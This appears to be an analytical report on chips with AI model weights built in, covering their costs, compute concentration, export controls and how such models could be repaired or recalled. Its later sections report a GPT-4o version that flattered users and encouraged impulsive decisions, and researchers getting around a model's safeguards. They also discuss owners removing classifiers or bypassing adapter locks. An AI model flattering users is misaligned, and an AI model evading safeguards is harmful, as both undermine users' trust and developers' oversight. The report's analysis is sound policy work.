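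These sums overstate the buyers' enthusiasm, because the sellers offered them shares in return. AMD gave Meta and OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, for as little as a cent each. Each company could get about 10% of AMD if it buys enough chips and meets other conditions. AMD recorded a cost of $1.07 billion for these warrants in the third quarter alone, more than two thirds of the guaranteed price of Taalas. Cerebras and Qualcomm also gave their customers warrants. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at TECHnalysis Research, thinks the incentives helped AMD's sales but that demand for a serious alternative to NVIDIA mattered more.

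The purchases weaken the case for weight-fixed chips, because a company that has already paid for a GPU saves only its running costs by switching it off. If hardware makes up four fifths of the 5 cents per million tokens in the earlier example, running costs are 1 cent. The electricity for the weight-fixed machine costs 0.4 cents, so switching saves only 0.6 cents per million tokens. Even at five trillion tokens a day, the machine would need more than 13 years to pay for itself.

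That calculation applies only if the GPUs would otherwise sit idle. While processors are scarce, a laboratory can use the freed GPUs for training or for another model, so each one is still worth its full cost. Weight-fixed chips are therefore most attractive during a shortage. If the chips ordered in 2026 end the shortage by the time a frontier model is ready to be built into a chip, GPU owners will have much less reason to buy other hardware.

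### Forecasts from people with something to sell

Most of the public forecasts come from people who would profit if the forecasts came true. The most specific is from Taalas. Bajic predicted in February 2026, while presenting his first chip and announcing new investment, that there would be a frontier model on the HC2 by the winter. AMD had announced no such product by December, though the winter isn't over. The forecast for Frozen v2 can't be tested before 2028, and Google could cancel the project without ever confirming that it existed.

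In August, Futurum gave a broader reason to expect more specialised chips, arguing that AI agents were sharply reducing the cost of starting a new chip design. This would help weight-fixed chips more than most, because they need a new version for every model. But agents can't make photomasks cheaper, and masks made up $14 million of the $30 million assumed earlier for building R1 into chips. Even if engineering and testing cost nothing, the break-even time at a trillion tokens a day would fall from about 1,160 days to 810, which is still more than two years for a single model.

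In October Su predicted that the market for data-centre AI accelerators could reach $1.5 trillion by 2030. She also put inference at about 60% of the AI market, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Sees AI Inference Boom Fueling $1.5T Demand* (2026). If that share applied to accelerators in 2030, inference chips would bring in about $900 billion a year. One percent of that would be $9 billion, three times the maximum price of Taalas. Such a market would make it easier to spread the cost of masks, but Su didn't predict how much of it would go to chips with fixed models. She was promoting Helios at the time, and AMD profits from growth in inference whichever kind of chip customers choose.

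The sceptics also have interests. Van den hove's research centre develops the technology he recommends, and Criveti's employer sells AI hardware. Criveti expects most companies to use a mixture of general-purpose and custom chips. His forecast is the easiest to believe because Google, Microsoft and Meta already work that way, but it is so broad that it could be right whether weight-fixed chips succeed or fail.

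If The Information's sources described it correctly, Google's decision to drop the first Frozen design is more informative than any of these forecasts, because Google was not promoting a product and could compare the chip's likely life with its own plans for Gemini. But Google replaces Gemini often. A company that expected to keep a small model for three years could reasonably decide to build the same chip.

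## What chips made for one model do to the concentration of AI compute

A few companies own most AI compute, the processing power needed to train and run large models. Chips made for one model could strengthen or weaken those companies' position, depending mainly on how large the model is and which parts of the supply chain are in short supply.

### Five owners, four designers and one main manufacturer

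Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million NVIDIA H100 processors, and most of that was its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

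OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, so it depends partly on a company that sells a competing model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, all with wide margins of error. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers, including Meta's laboratory and xAI, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

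Chip design and manufacturing are even more concentrated. NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. NVIDIA also depends on a few buyers, with its four or five largest customers bringing in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

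### The parts that ran short

Advanced packaging joins a processor to its HBM on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon. In late 2024 and early 2025, TSMC's packaging capacity was the main limit on AI chip production, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded that capacity, and HBM became the limit, partly because newer processors use more of it. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 GB, twice as much as the H200. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out and that it expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

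Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while processor silicon stayed at 13 or 14%. The silicon was easier to get because the four big chip designers used only about 12% of the world's output at 3 to 5 nanometres and could outbid the phone and computer companies that also wanted it. Epoch AI expects the silicon to become harder to get as more AI chips move to the 3-nanometre process.

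AI companies also need more and more electricity. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as the chips inside it. A chip that needs less power can therefore help an owner who can't get a bigger grid connection.

Quartz reports that a severe compute shortage inside Google caused friction and led Google Cloud to decline business from outside customers. Quartz names none of those customers and relies on other outlets for parts of its story, so this is weak evidence about how much business Google turned away. If the report is true, the largest owner of AI compute kept scarce capacity for itself, and companies that rent compute had to look elsewhere. Google reportedly started the Frozen v2 project partly to relieve this shortage.

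### How fixed chips could concentrate compute

The cost of building a model into chips depends little on how many people use it. In the earlier example, a new model cost $30 million for a 30-chip machine and $1 million for a single chip. The table spreads those sums over one year of use.

| Tokens a day | One-off cost per million tokens, 30-chip model | One-off cost per million tokens, one-chip model |
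|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $8.22 | 27 cents |
| 250 billion | 33 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 5 trillion | 1.6 cents | 0.05 cents |

A GPU rack runs DeepSeek R1 for 5 to 14 cents per million tokens, hardware included. On these assumptions, only a company processing trillions of tokens a day could afford to replace its model every year. Chip design has always favoured large volumes, but a GPU's maker can spread the design cost over the users of every model that runs on it, while the maker of a weight-fixed chip has to recover part of the cost from the users of one model.

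A company that owns both the model and the chips also doesn't have to give its weights to an outside chip designer, and it can decide how long to keep the model in service. While OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, they would find it harder to use ones made for a single model. A cloud company that bought chips containing Claude could rent them only to Anthropic or its customers, so it would probably demand a long contract or ask Anthropic to pay for the chips in advance.

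Fixed chips also reduce what a cloud company can rent to others. Google can run Gemini on a TPU one month and rent that TPU to Anthropic the next, which it could not do with a Frozen chip. If Google bought Frozen chips instead of TPUs, the supply of compute for rent would shrink.

But Google might also use Frozen chips to free TPUs for other work. If it moved a tenth of Gemini's electricity to chips as efficient as its engineers projected, and demand stayed the same, it could free another 50 to 90% of Gemini's electricity, along with the TPUs it powered. Google could rent those TPUs out, which would help its competitors, or use them to train the next Gemini. However, demand for AI has grown so quickly that Google would probably need much of the gain to meet demand for Gemini.

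The second possibility matters for concentration because only programmable chips can train new models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference. If OpenAI could move all its inference to fixed chips, it could almost double its research compute without buying more GPUs. A smaller developer that couldn't afford the masks for fixed chips couldn't free up GPUs this way.

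### How they could spread it

Chips made for one model could instead reduce concentration, because they can avoid the components and manufacturing capacity that are in short supply. The HC1 needs no HBM, and Bajic says it needs no advanced packaging either. HBM and packaging together made up 78% of the component cost of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. The HC1 is also made on a 6-nanometre process, so it doesn't use the 3- to 5-nanometre capacity that the big designers want.

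When GPUs serve many users in batches, one HC1 can replace one or two H200s running Llama 3.1 8B. Ten thousand HC1s would therefore free 10,000 to 20,000 H200s for other models, along with up to 2.8 million GB of HBM. Companies that never bought an HC1 would benefit too, because they would face less competition for GPUs.

This argument applies only to chips that contain the weights. Frozen v2 would load its weights from memory, so it would probably still need HBM. Liu and colleagues' design for gpt-oss-120b fixes the weights in the chip, but it still uses HBM for long texts and needs a 5-nanometre process. TSMC makes the HC1, so the chip adds to the supply of AI compute but doesn't reduce the world's dependence on TSMC.

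Weight-fixed chips could also help small buyers, who have too few simultaneous users to run a model cheaply on a GPU. An HC1 is efficient even for a single user and fits in an ordinary server. Since Llama's weights are openly available, a chip company could sell these cards to a hospital or a school without asking a frontier lab to supply a model.

Much of this is still a claim or an inference.

| Premise | Evidence by December 2026 |
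|---|---|
| A chip can run a language model without HBM | The HC1 does so for 8 billion weights and short texts; for larger models there are only simulations |
| It needs no advanced packaging | Taalas claims this, and it is plausible for a single chip without HBM |
| An older process is good enough | The HC1 works at 6 nanometres; nobody has shown this for a frontier model |
| It costs a twentieth as much to build | Taalas claims this but has published no price |
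| Small buyers can get the cards | Taalas offered a chatbot and an online service, which don't show that it would sell cards in small numbers |
| Large models have high one-off costs | Estimates only; Taalas has not published the cost of its masks |
| Companies with their own models and chips gain most | Plausible, but Google reportedly dropped its weight-fixed design |

AMD's purchase of Taalas weakens the hope that these chips would bring in new suppliers. The only company known to have manufactured a chip with a language model's weights fixed in it now belongs to one of the four designers that already dominate the market. AMD has no factories of its own, but it orders far more chips from TSMC than Taalas did and has many more customers, so it could sell far more cards with these chips. It could also sell them only as part of large systems with its GPUs.

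The two cases mostly concern different sizes of model. For a small open model, the one-off cost is low enough for many companies to pay, and the chip removes the advantage of batching. For a frontier model, the cost favours companies that have very large demand and own their model's weights. Weight-fixed chips could therefore spread the use of small models while concentrating the ability to build and run the best models.

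### Why one total is no longer enough

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second divided by the number an H100 can do. Epoch AI concedes that this is an imperfect guide to real performance, but it works reasonably well for programmable chips because their owners can use them for almost any model.

It works badly for the HC1. Each token of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 16 billion operations, so 17,000 tokens a second take 272 trillion. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

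272 ÷ 1,980 = 0.14 H100-equivalents

By that measure, an HC1 counts as a seventh of an H100. When serving Llama 3.1 8B, it matches at least one H200 for batched requests and, by Taalas's figures, 74 H200s for a single user. It cannot run any other model or train one.

Suppose one company owns 20,000 H200s, while another owns 5,000 H200s and 15,000 HC1s. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and can in theory generate about 15,900 tokens a second in batches.

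| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 H200s | 5,000 H200s, 15,000 HC1s |
| H100-equivalents | 20,000 | about 7,100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tokens a second | 318 million | 335 million |
| A newer model of the same size, tokens a second | 318 million | 80 million |
| Time for a training run that takes A 30 days | 30 days | 120 days |

Company B looks about a third as powerful as A when measured by arithmetic, and slightly more powerful when measured by tokens. Neither measure shows that B would need four times as long to train a model, or that it would lose three quarters of its output if its customers wanted a different model. B's fixed chips could help with training indirectly, for example by generating training text for a new model, but they couldn't train it.

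Analysts could count programmable compute separately and list the output of fixed chips for each model. For now, separating them would make little difference because hardly any fixed chips exist. It would matter if a government used total compute to judge how quickly another country could train a dangerous model, or to decide which chips to let that country buy.

### How US export rules would class the HC1

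The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, mainly uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

Contract manufacturers such as TSMC can't easily check a customer's claims about a chip's speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that some customers misrepresent their chips and that even the design file may not be enough to check their claims. A manufacturer knows which process it used and can find out how many transistors are in the finished product. The agency therefore told manufacturers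 to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the most strictly controlled category unless certain conditions are met.

The HC1 meets the agency's definition of an advanced chip, which includes logic made at 16 or 14 nanometres or less, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Under the January 2025 rule, a packaging company could lift the presumption by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit would rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The HC1 exceeds all three limits with 53 billion transistors, although most of them probably only help store or apply one small model's weights.

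The other way to lift the presumption is to have a trusted designer. The agency's list of approved designers from January 2025 includes AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and NVIDIA, but not Taalas. As a Canadian company, Taalas could probably have qualified for a temporary status while it applied for approval. AMD completed its purchase on 17 November 2026. Two days later, a new rule took effect that narrowed the options for designers without either status, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that designers in some countries, including Israel, can't get the temporary status. These rules make it harder for a new company to enter the market, whatever kind of chip it designs.

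With the presumption lifted, the chip's speed decides. The agency's October 2023 thresholds put a data-centre chip in the strictest category at a TPP of 4,800, and in a second category from 2,400 if it also does enough arithmetic for its area. (Chips with especially dense arithmetic reach both categories at lower scores.) Taalas has not published the HC1's peak speed or the size of the numbers it multiplies, so any estimate has to start from its output:

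- 272 trillion operations × 8 bits = about 2,200, which is below both thresholds
- 272 trillion operations × 16 bits = about 4,400, which falls in the second category

If the chip can process two users' tokens at the same time, both figures double. The HC1 is therefore borderline, and a larger successor could easily fall into the strictest category.

Another rule shows how poorly the existing measures fit such a chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency has been willing since January 2026 to consider exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States, and Taalas announced the HC1 five weeks too late. But the bandwidth limit would not have excluded the HC1, because it counts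 only DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, and the HC1 keeps its weights in mask ROM. To match the HC1's speed for one user, a GPU would have to read 3 GB of weights 17,000 times a second, or 51,000 GB a second, which is about eight times the limit.

The November 2026 rule also covers rented compute. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company from China or another restricted country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s or H200s. If the HC1's TPP is 4,400, about 2,750 of them would fit under the limit and could generate four times as many Llama tokens as 750 H200s. If its TPP is 2,200, the rule may not cover it.

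This may not be a loophole, because the agency's stated worry is that China could use advanced chips to develop military AI, and an HC1 can't train anything. Anyone can also download Llama 3.1 8B. But exporting a chip with a closed frontier model would put that model in another country. The Biden administration introduced a control on exporting the weights of advanced models in January 2025, but nobody enforced it, and the same November rule removed it. A future rule on weight-fixed chips would need to account for which model is on the chip as well as the chip's speed.

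### Whether Chinese factories could make them

China has a stronger reason than most countries to want chips without HBM. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before US controls closed that market. Chinese companies design their own AI chips and delivered 1.65 million of the 4 million sold in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. But most chip designs for large models still need fast memory.

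*AI baked into silicon*, a commentary on the HC1, suggests that China might be able to make such chips because Taalas uses manufacturing technology that is a few generations old. The manufacturing process does seem to be within China's reach. SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, has made 7-nanometre processors for Huawei since 2023, and TSMC's 6-nanometre process is a refinement of its 7-nanometre one. China also has suitable models, since DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their weights. A Chinese company would still have to develop its own version of Taalas's base chip, and SMIC would have to make it without the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for the finest details.

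A small model might not even need an advanced process. BitROM's simulated memory block stores about 5 million bits per square millimetre at 65 nanometres. If area shrinks with the square of the feature size, that becomes about 27 million at 28 nanometres. An 8-billion-weight model with ternary weights contains 12.7 billion bits:

12.7 billion bits ÷ 27 million bits per mm² = about 470 mm²

That would fit on one large chip, with some room for the KV cache. Ordinary 28-nanometre technology is also outside the US definition of advanced logic. Nobody has manufactured such a chip, and ternary models need special training, but the calculation suggests that export controls on advanced factories wouldn't prevent China from building small models into hardware.

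This probably wouldn't help China much, according to the commentary. Developers release new frontier models every six months or so, and the commentary argues that factories should use their limited capacity for more flexible chips. That argument is convincing if China is mainly short of advanced wafers. But if HBM is scarcer, some of China's wafers can't become good GPUs anyway, and it would be sensible to use them for weight-fixed chips. Those chips could serve ordinary users while China's GPUs trained new models. Public figures don't show clearly which shortage is worse, and SMIC's spare capacity is unknown.

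### What a buyer country would get

The same commentary proposes that a country could buy a million chips containing a model adapted to its language and culture. The country could run public services on them without depending on a foreign provider, and the seller would know that the buyer couldn't use them to run other models, such as a military one.

The buyer would gain some independence. A foreign government can order a cloud company to stop serving a customer, as the November rule shows, but it can't easily switch off cards in another country's own data centres. Sensitive data could also stay in the country. If adapting a one-chip model costs about $1 million, even a small state could afford to have its own version made.

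A country would need far fewer than a million chips. If 10 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would use an average of 1.2 million tokens a second, or 5.8 million at peak if peak demand were five times the average. About 340 HC1s could handle that peak. So could about 730 H200s, even if each reached only half its theoretical speed in batches, and their owner could load a better model every few months. For a country that can buy GPUs, weight-fixed chips would lower electricity bills and give faster answers but add hardly any independence.

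Chips made for one model make more sense for countries that can't buy enough GPUs. The November rule requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. If cards like the HC1 stay below the thresholds, buyers in those countries could get them more easily than GPUs. The US government might prefer this, since the cards would let a country use AI without giving it the means to train its own models.

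The buyer would then depend on foreign companies for every new model. A country with GPUs can download new weights or train its own, even if nobody will sell it another chip. A country with weight-fixed chips would have to order new ones from the designer and the factory, and the government of either company's country could refuse an export licence. Until the new chips arrived, the buyer would have to keep using the old model. It could prepare for breakdowns by buying spare cards at the start, which is much easier for a model on one chip than for one that needs thirty different chips.

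## Correcting or withdrawing a model that is built into a chip

A buyer who keeps using an old model is still exposed to its faults, and developers often discover serious ones only after release. So far they have been able to repair or withdraw a model within days, because they run it on chips that can load another one. A weight-fixed chip rules out repairs that change the built-in weights, and whether other repairs work depends mostly on who has the chip.

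### Five ways to change a released model

A developer can load new weights or add an adapter. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It can add filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. It can also restrict access to the model or switch it off.

All five work on an architecture-fixed chip, as long as the repaired model has the same architecture. If the chip has no circuits for adapters, the developer can merge the adapter into the weights before loading them, which doesn't make the file any larger. A weight-fixed chip leaves fewer options. The first two columns of the table assume that the developer runs the chips itself.

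| | Architecture-fixed chip | Weight-fixed chip in the developer's data centre | Weight-fixed chip after a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New weights** | A new file | New chips | New chips, if the owner buys them |
| **Adapter** | Yes | Yes, if the chip has memory for it | Only if the owner installs it |
| **System prompt** | Yes | Yes, but it leaves less room for text | Only if the owner uses it |
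| **Filters** | Yes | Yes, usually on other processors | Only if the owner runs them |
| **Access** | The developer can end it | The developer can end it, but the chip has no other use | The developer can't end it unless the chip has a lock |

Even the remaining options, system prompts and filters, have greater drawbacks on a chip like the HC1. The system prompt shares the SRAM with the user's text, and at 16 bits per number, 1,000 tokens of instructions would take up about 12% of the chip's transistors. The HC1 writes a 1,000-token answer in about 0.06 seconds, so a filter that takes 0.1 seconds to check it would nearly triple the wait.

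### What fits in an adapter

Many of the weight tables in Llama 3.1 8B measure 4,096 by 4,096, which makes 16.8 million weights each. An adapter of rank 16, the size used for BitROM, adds two tables of 16 by 4,096 numbers:

2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the fixed table

Adapters for all the tables in all 32 layers would contain about 42 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they would fill 84 MB, as much as the KV cache for 640 tokens of text, so memory is not the main obstacle.

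The adapter's rank of 16 is a tighter limit. Only 16 numbers pass between its two tables, so whatever it adds to a layer's output is a mixture of 16 patterns. Retraining all the weights could change the output in up to 4,096 independent ways. Getting a model to flatter users less might need only a few patterns, while teaching it a large body of new facts would probably need many more than 16.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters with full retraining. Adapters learned just as well from small and medium-sized sets of examples, but did worse when the examples contained more information than the adapters could store. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, even adapters of rank 1 matched full retraining. These results are encouraging because developers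 use both kinds of training to shape a model's behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues got weaker results with the ternary models that BitROM is meant to hold. On DROP, a test that requires counting or calculating from a passage, adapters raised the 7-billion-weight model's score from 10.8 to 15.1 out of 100. On two tests of predicting ordinary text, the model improved by only about 2% and 4%. The gain on SQuAD was larger, but much of it may have come from learning how to phrase an answer, since the model without adapters often gave some of the right words but rarely the exact answer. Neither group tried to repair a safety fault in a model with built-in weights.

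An adapter also leaves the original weights in place, so anyone who clears the adapter memory gets the old model back. This means developers can't use an adapter to delete private data or dangerous knowledge from a chip. Adapters can also weaken a model's safeguards, so it matters who can load them.

A designer could make more of the model rewritable. Li suggests leaving the feed-forward weights in the wiring and moving the attention weights, 30–40% of the model, into SRAM. Li expects such a chip to keep 70–80% of the energy advantage, but it would be much larger. At Li's figure of 0.3 square micrometres per bit of SRAM, TinyLlama's attention weights would take up 400 to 530 square millimetres at 4 bits per weight, compared with 520 for Li's whole TinyLlama chip.

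### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a sycophantic new version of GPT-4o, which flattered them, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rewrote the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

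With weight-fixed chips, OpenAI could have rewritten the prompt just as quickly. Restoring the old version would have depended on which version was wired into the chips. If the chips had contained the old version and the update had been an adapter, OpenAI could have deleted the adapter. The update could plausibly have been an adapter, because it came from further training on example answers and reinforcement learning. If the chips had contained the faulty version, OpenAI would have had to train an adapter to undo the fault, or go back to older chips if it still had them. New chips would have taken at least two months, even at the speed Taalas claims.

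A developer could prepare for such cases by building only the pre-trained model into the chip and keeping all later training in an adapter. It could then revise the model's behaviour as often as it liked. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, which is only slightly longer than it takes to make a new chip. But later training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so a chip without its adapter would lack that training. An adapter also might not be able to hold everything a frontier model learns in later training.

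More testing before manufacture might not have helped. OpenAI reports that its automated tests looked good and that users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. A developer could run a model on programmable chips for a few months and build it into hardware only after users had found its worst faults. This would be safer but would use up months of the model's already short commercial life.

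### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

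The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected to "recalling a commercial model", arguing that the method exposed only abilities that weaker models also had. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a small model that detects and blocks harmful requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic mentions no change to Fable's weights.

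The same repair would have worked on weight-fixed chips in a data centre that Anthropic controlled, with the classifier and Opus 4.8 running on other processors. The shutdown would have been harder to manage, because the chips with Fable built in would have sat idle for almost 19 days when Anthropic needed extra capacity for its other models.

If Anthropic had sold such chips abroad, it could not have carried out the order. The new classifier would have worked only for owners who chose to install it. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so an owner who removed the classifiers would have had something closer to Mythos. Some of Fable's defences would have remained in the weights, because they come from training the model to refuse.

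### The price of switching off

A developer can always switch off weight-fixed chips in its own data centre, but it would lose much more money than the owner of GPUs. The earlier break-even example shows how much. To serve five trillion tokens a day, an operator buys 1,157 machines for about $146 million, including the masks. After that, a million tokens cost 0.4 cents in electricity, compared with 5 cents on GPUs. If the operator withdraws the model and moves its users to GPUs, its costs rise by:

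5 million × ($0.05 − $0.004) = $230,000 a day

If a serious fault were found after two months, the machines would have saved about $14 million, and withdrawing the model would forfeit the other $132 million in savings. If the operator had bought GPUs instead, it could load the repaired model onto them and lose almost nothing.

$132 million would probably not deter a company that large from withdrawing a model with a catastrophic fault, because it would have more to lose from lawsuits and from customers leaving. The pressure to keep a faulty model in service would be greatest with moderate faults, such as sycophancy, where managers could persuade themselves that a new system prompt or an imperfect filter was good enough. An operator could reduce that pressure by keeping spare GPUs for the users of a withdrawn model, but these would cancel part of the savings from building the model into chips.

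### After the chip has been sold

In *AI baked into silicon*, Johan Falk compares a chip with a built-in model to openly released weights. In both cases, nobody supervises or records how people use the model, and the developer cannot revoke access or send out a correction.

Falk sees two differences between open weights and a model built into a chip. Anyone can retrain open weights, but changing a built-in model requires getting into the chip's adapter memory, which he considers harder but possible. Downloaded weights can also be copied millions of times, while each additional user of a built-in model needs another chip.

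Falk adds that the cheapest chips will spread most widely and will contain the least capable models. Such models are unlikely to help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. He worries more about disinformation, because even a weak model can write persuasive messages. He concludes that developers must test a model thoroughly before they build it into millions of chips, but concedes that today's tests are far from complete.

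The comparison applies to a chip on the customer's premises, but not to the HC1 as Taalas offered it in February, because customers used that chip through an online service that the company could monitor or close.

How hard it is to change the model depends on the manufacturer. Bajic presents adapters as a feature of the HC1, so someone who owned the card might be able to load one without bypassing any security. A manufacturer could instead make the chip accept only adapters with the developer's digital signature. That would protect the safeguards, but the owner would depend on the developer for every adjustment.

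The limit on copying matters only for closed models, since anyone can already download an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B. Selling a closed model on chips would have a real advantage over releasing the file, because the seller would know how many chips exist and could record who bought them, and every chip eventually breaks.

Falk's example of disinformation involves a few thousand cheap devices. A single HC1 running all day could generate about 1.5 billion tokens, or 15 million messages of 100 tokens each. That is far more than most groups could get anyone to read, so the supply of chips is unlikely to limit them. A GPU serving requests in batches can generate about as much in total, so the HC1 adds little to the danger of disinformation.

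The reassurance about small models may not last. Falk himself expects ternary weights to quickly narrow the gap between models that fit on a chip and models that are really useful. Taalas also plans to put two and a half times as many weights on each second-generation chip.

### Faults that no update could remove

Computer companies have sold hardware with permanent faults before. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes made mistakes in division. The chip divided using a table built into its circuits, and five entries that should have been 2 were 0. When it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, the answer was 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

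Intel had already discovered the fault but continued to sell the chip. At first it replaced processors only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. It estimated that a typical user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated once every 24 days and stopped shipping computers with the chip. In December Intel offered a replacement to every owner. Only a small share of owners asked for one, but Intel later put the cost at $475 million.

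Programmers also worked around the fault with software that checked whether a division might use one of the bad entries. If so, it multiplied both numbers by 15/16, which leads to a different part of the table without changing the answer. This worked because engineers knew exactly which five entries were wrong. Nobody can identify a small set of weights that makes a language model sycophantic, and there may not be one. A filter has to classify the model's output instead, so it will miss some cases.

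Starting with the Pentium Pro in 1995, Intel's processors could load small corrections to their built-in instructions each time the computer started. Adapter memory, which holds a small set of changeable weights, similarly allows corrections to a chip whose main model weights are fixed.

A lock on that memory could have a fault that its maker can't correct, as happened with Apple's iPhones. The first code that an iPhone runs is in read-only memory, and it checks Apple's signature on the software that loads next. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a way to exploit a fault in this code on phones from the iPhone 4S (2011) to the iPhone X (2017). Apple could not correct the code in phones it had already sold.

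The danger to most owners was limited, because an attacker needed the phone itself and had to repeat the attack after each restart. These limits would do little to protect a chip with a built-in model, because the person trying to get past the lock might well be the owner, who has the chip in hand and can repeat the attack at will. If the code that checks adapters had such a fault, the lock would be broken on every chip of that design.

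### What the European Commission could demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its strongest power, set out in *Article 93*, is to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

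The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In September a spokesman said it could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 24 November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, and an open letter was calling for full enforcement, up to and including removing models from the market (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

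A provider can withdraw an online model by switching it off. It is harder to apply the rules to a model on a chip that someone has bought, though the Act seems to cover it. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu says that providers may place a model on the market as a "physical copy", which describes such a chip well.

It is less clear what a recall would involve. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI system, meaning a complete product, but not of a model. Recalling a system means any measure that aims to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled. If the same definition applies to models, a provider might satisfy it by offering refunds, even if many owners kept their chips. The definition also covers only systems held by "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI privately, so on a literal reading a recall would cover a hospital's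 cards but not a hobbyist's.

It may also be unclear who has to act. Meta developed Llama 3.1 8B, but Taalas built it into the HC1. If the Commission asked Meta to recall the model, Meta would have no list of the chips' owners. The Commission could try to treat the chip's seller as the provider of an AI system, but other parts of the Act govern AI systems. Contracts for future chips could settle this by requiring the seller to keep records and take chips back.

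Small models are also unlikely to be the Commission's priority. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight and training token, Llama 3.1 8B took:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about a fourteenth of the threshold. Article 93 doesn't limit recalls to models above the threshold, but a regulator would need a strong reason to recall a model that anyone can download. For a closed model, recalling chips could work better than recalling published weights, because nobody can collect every copy of a file, but manufacturers know how to take back physical products such as cars and toys.

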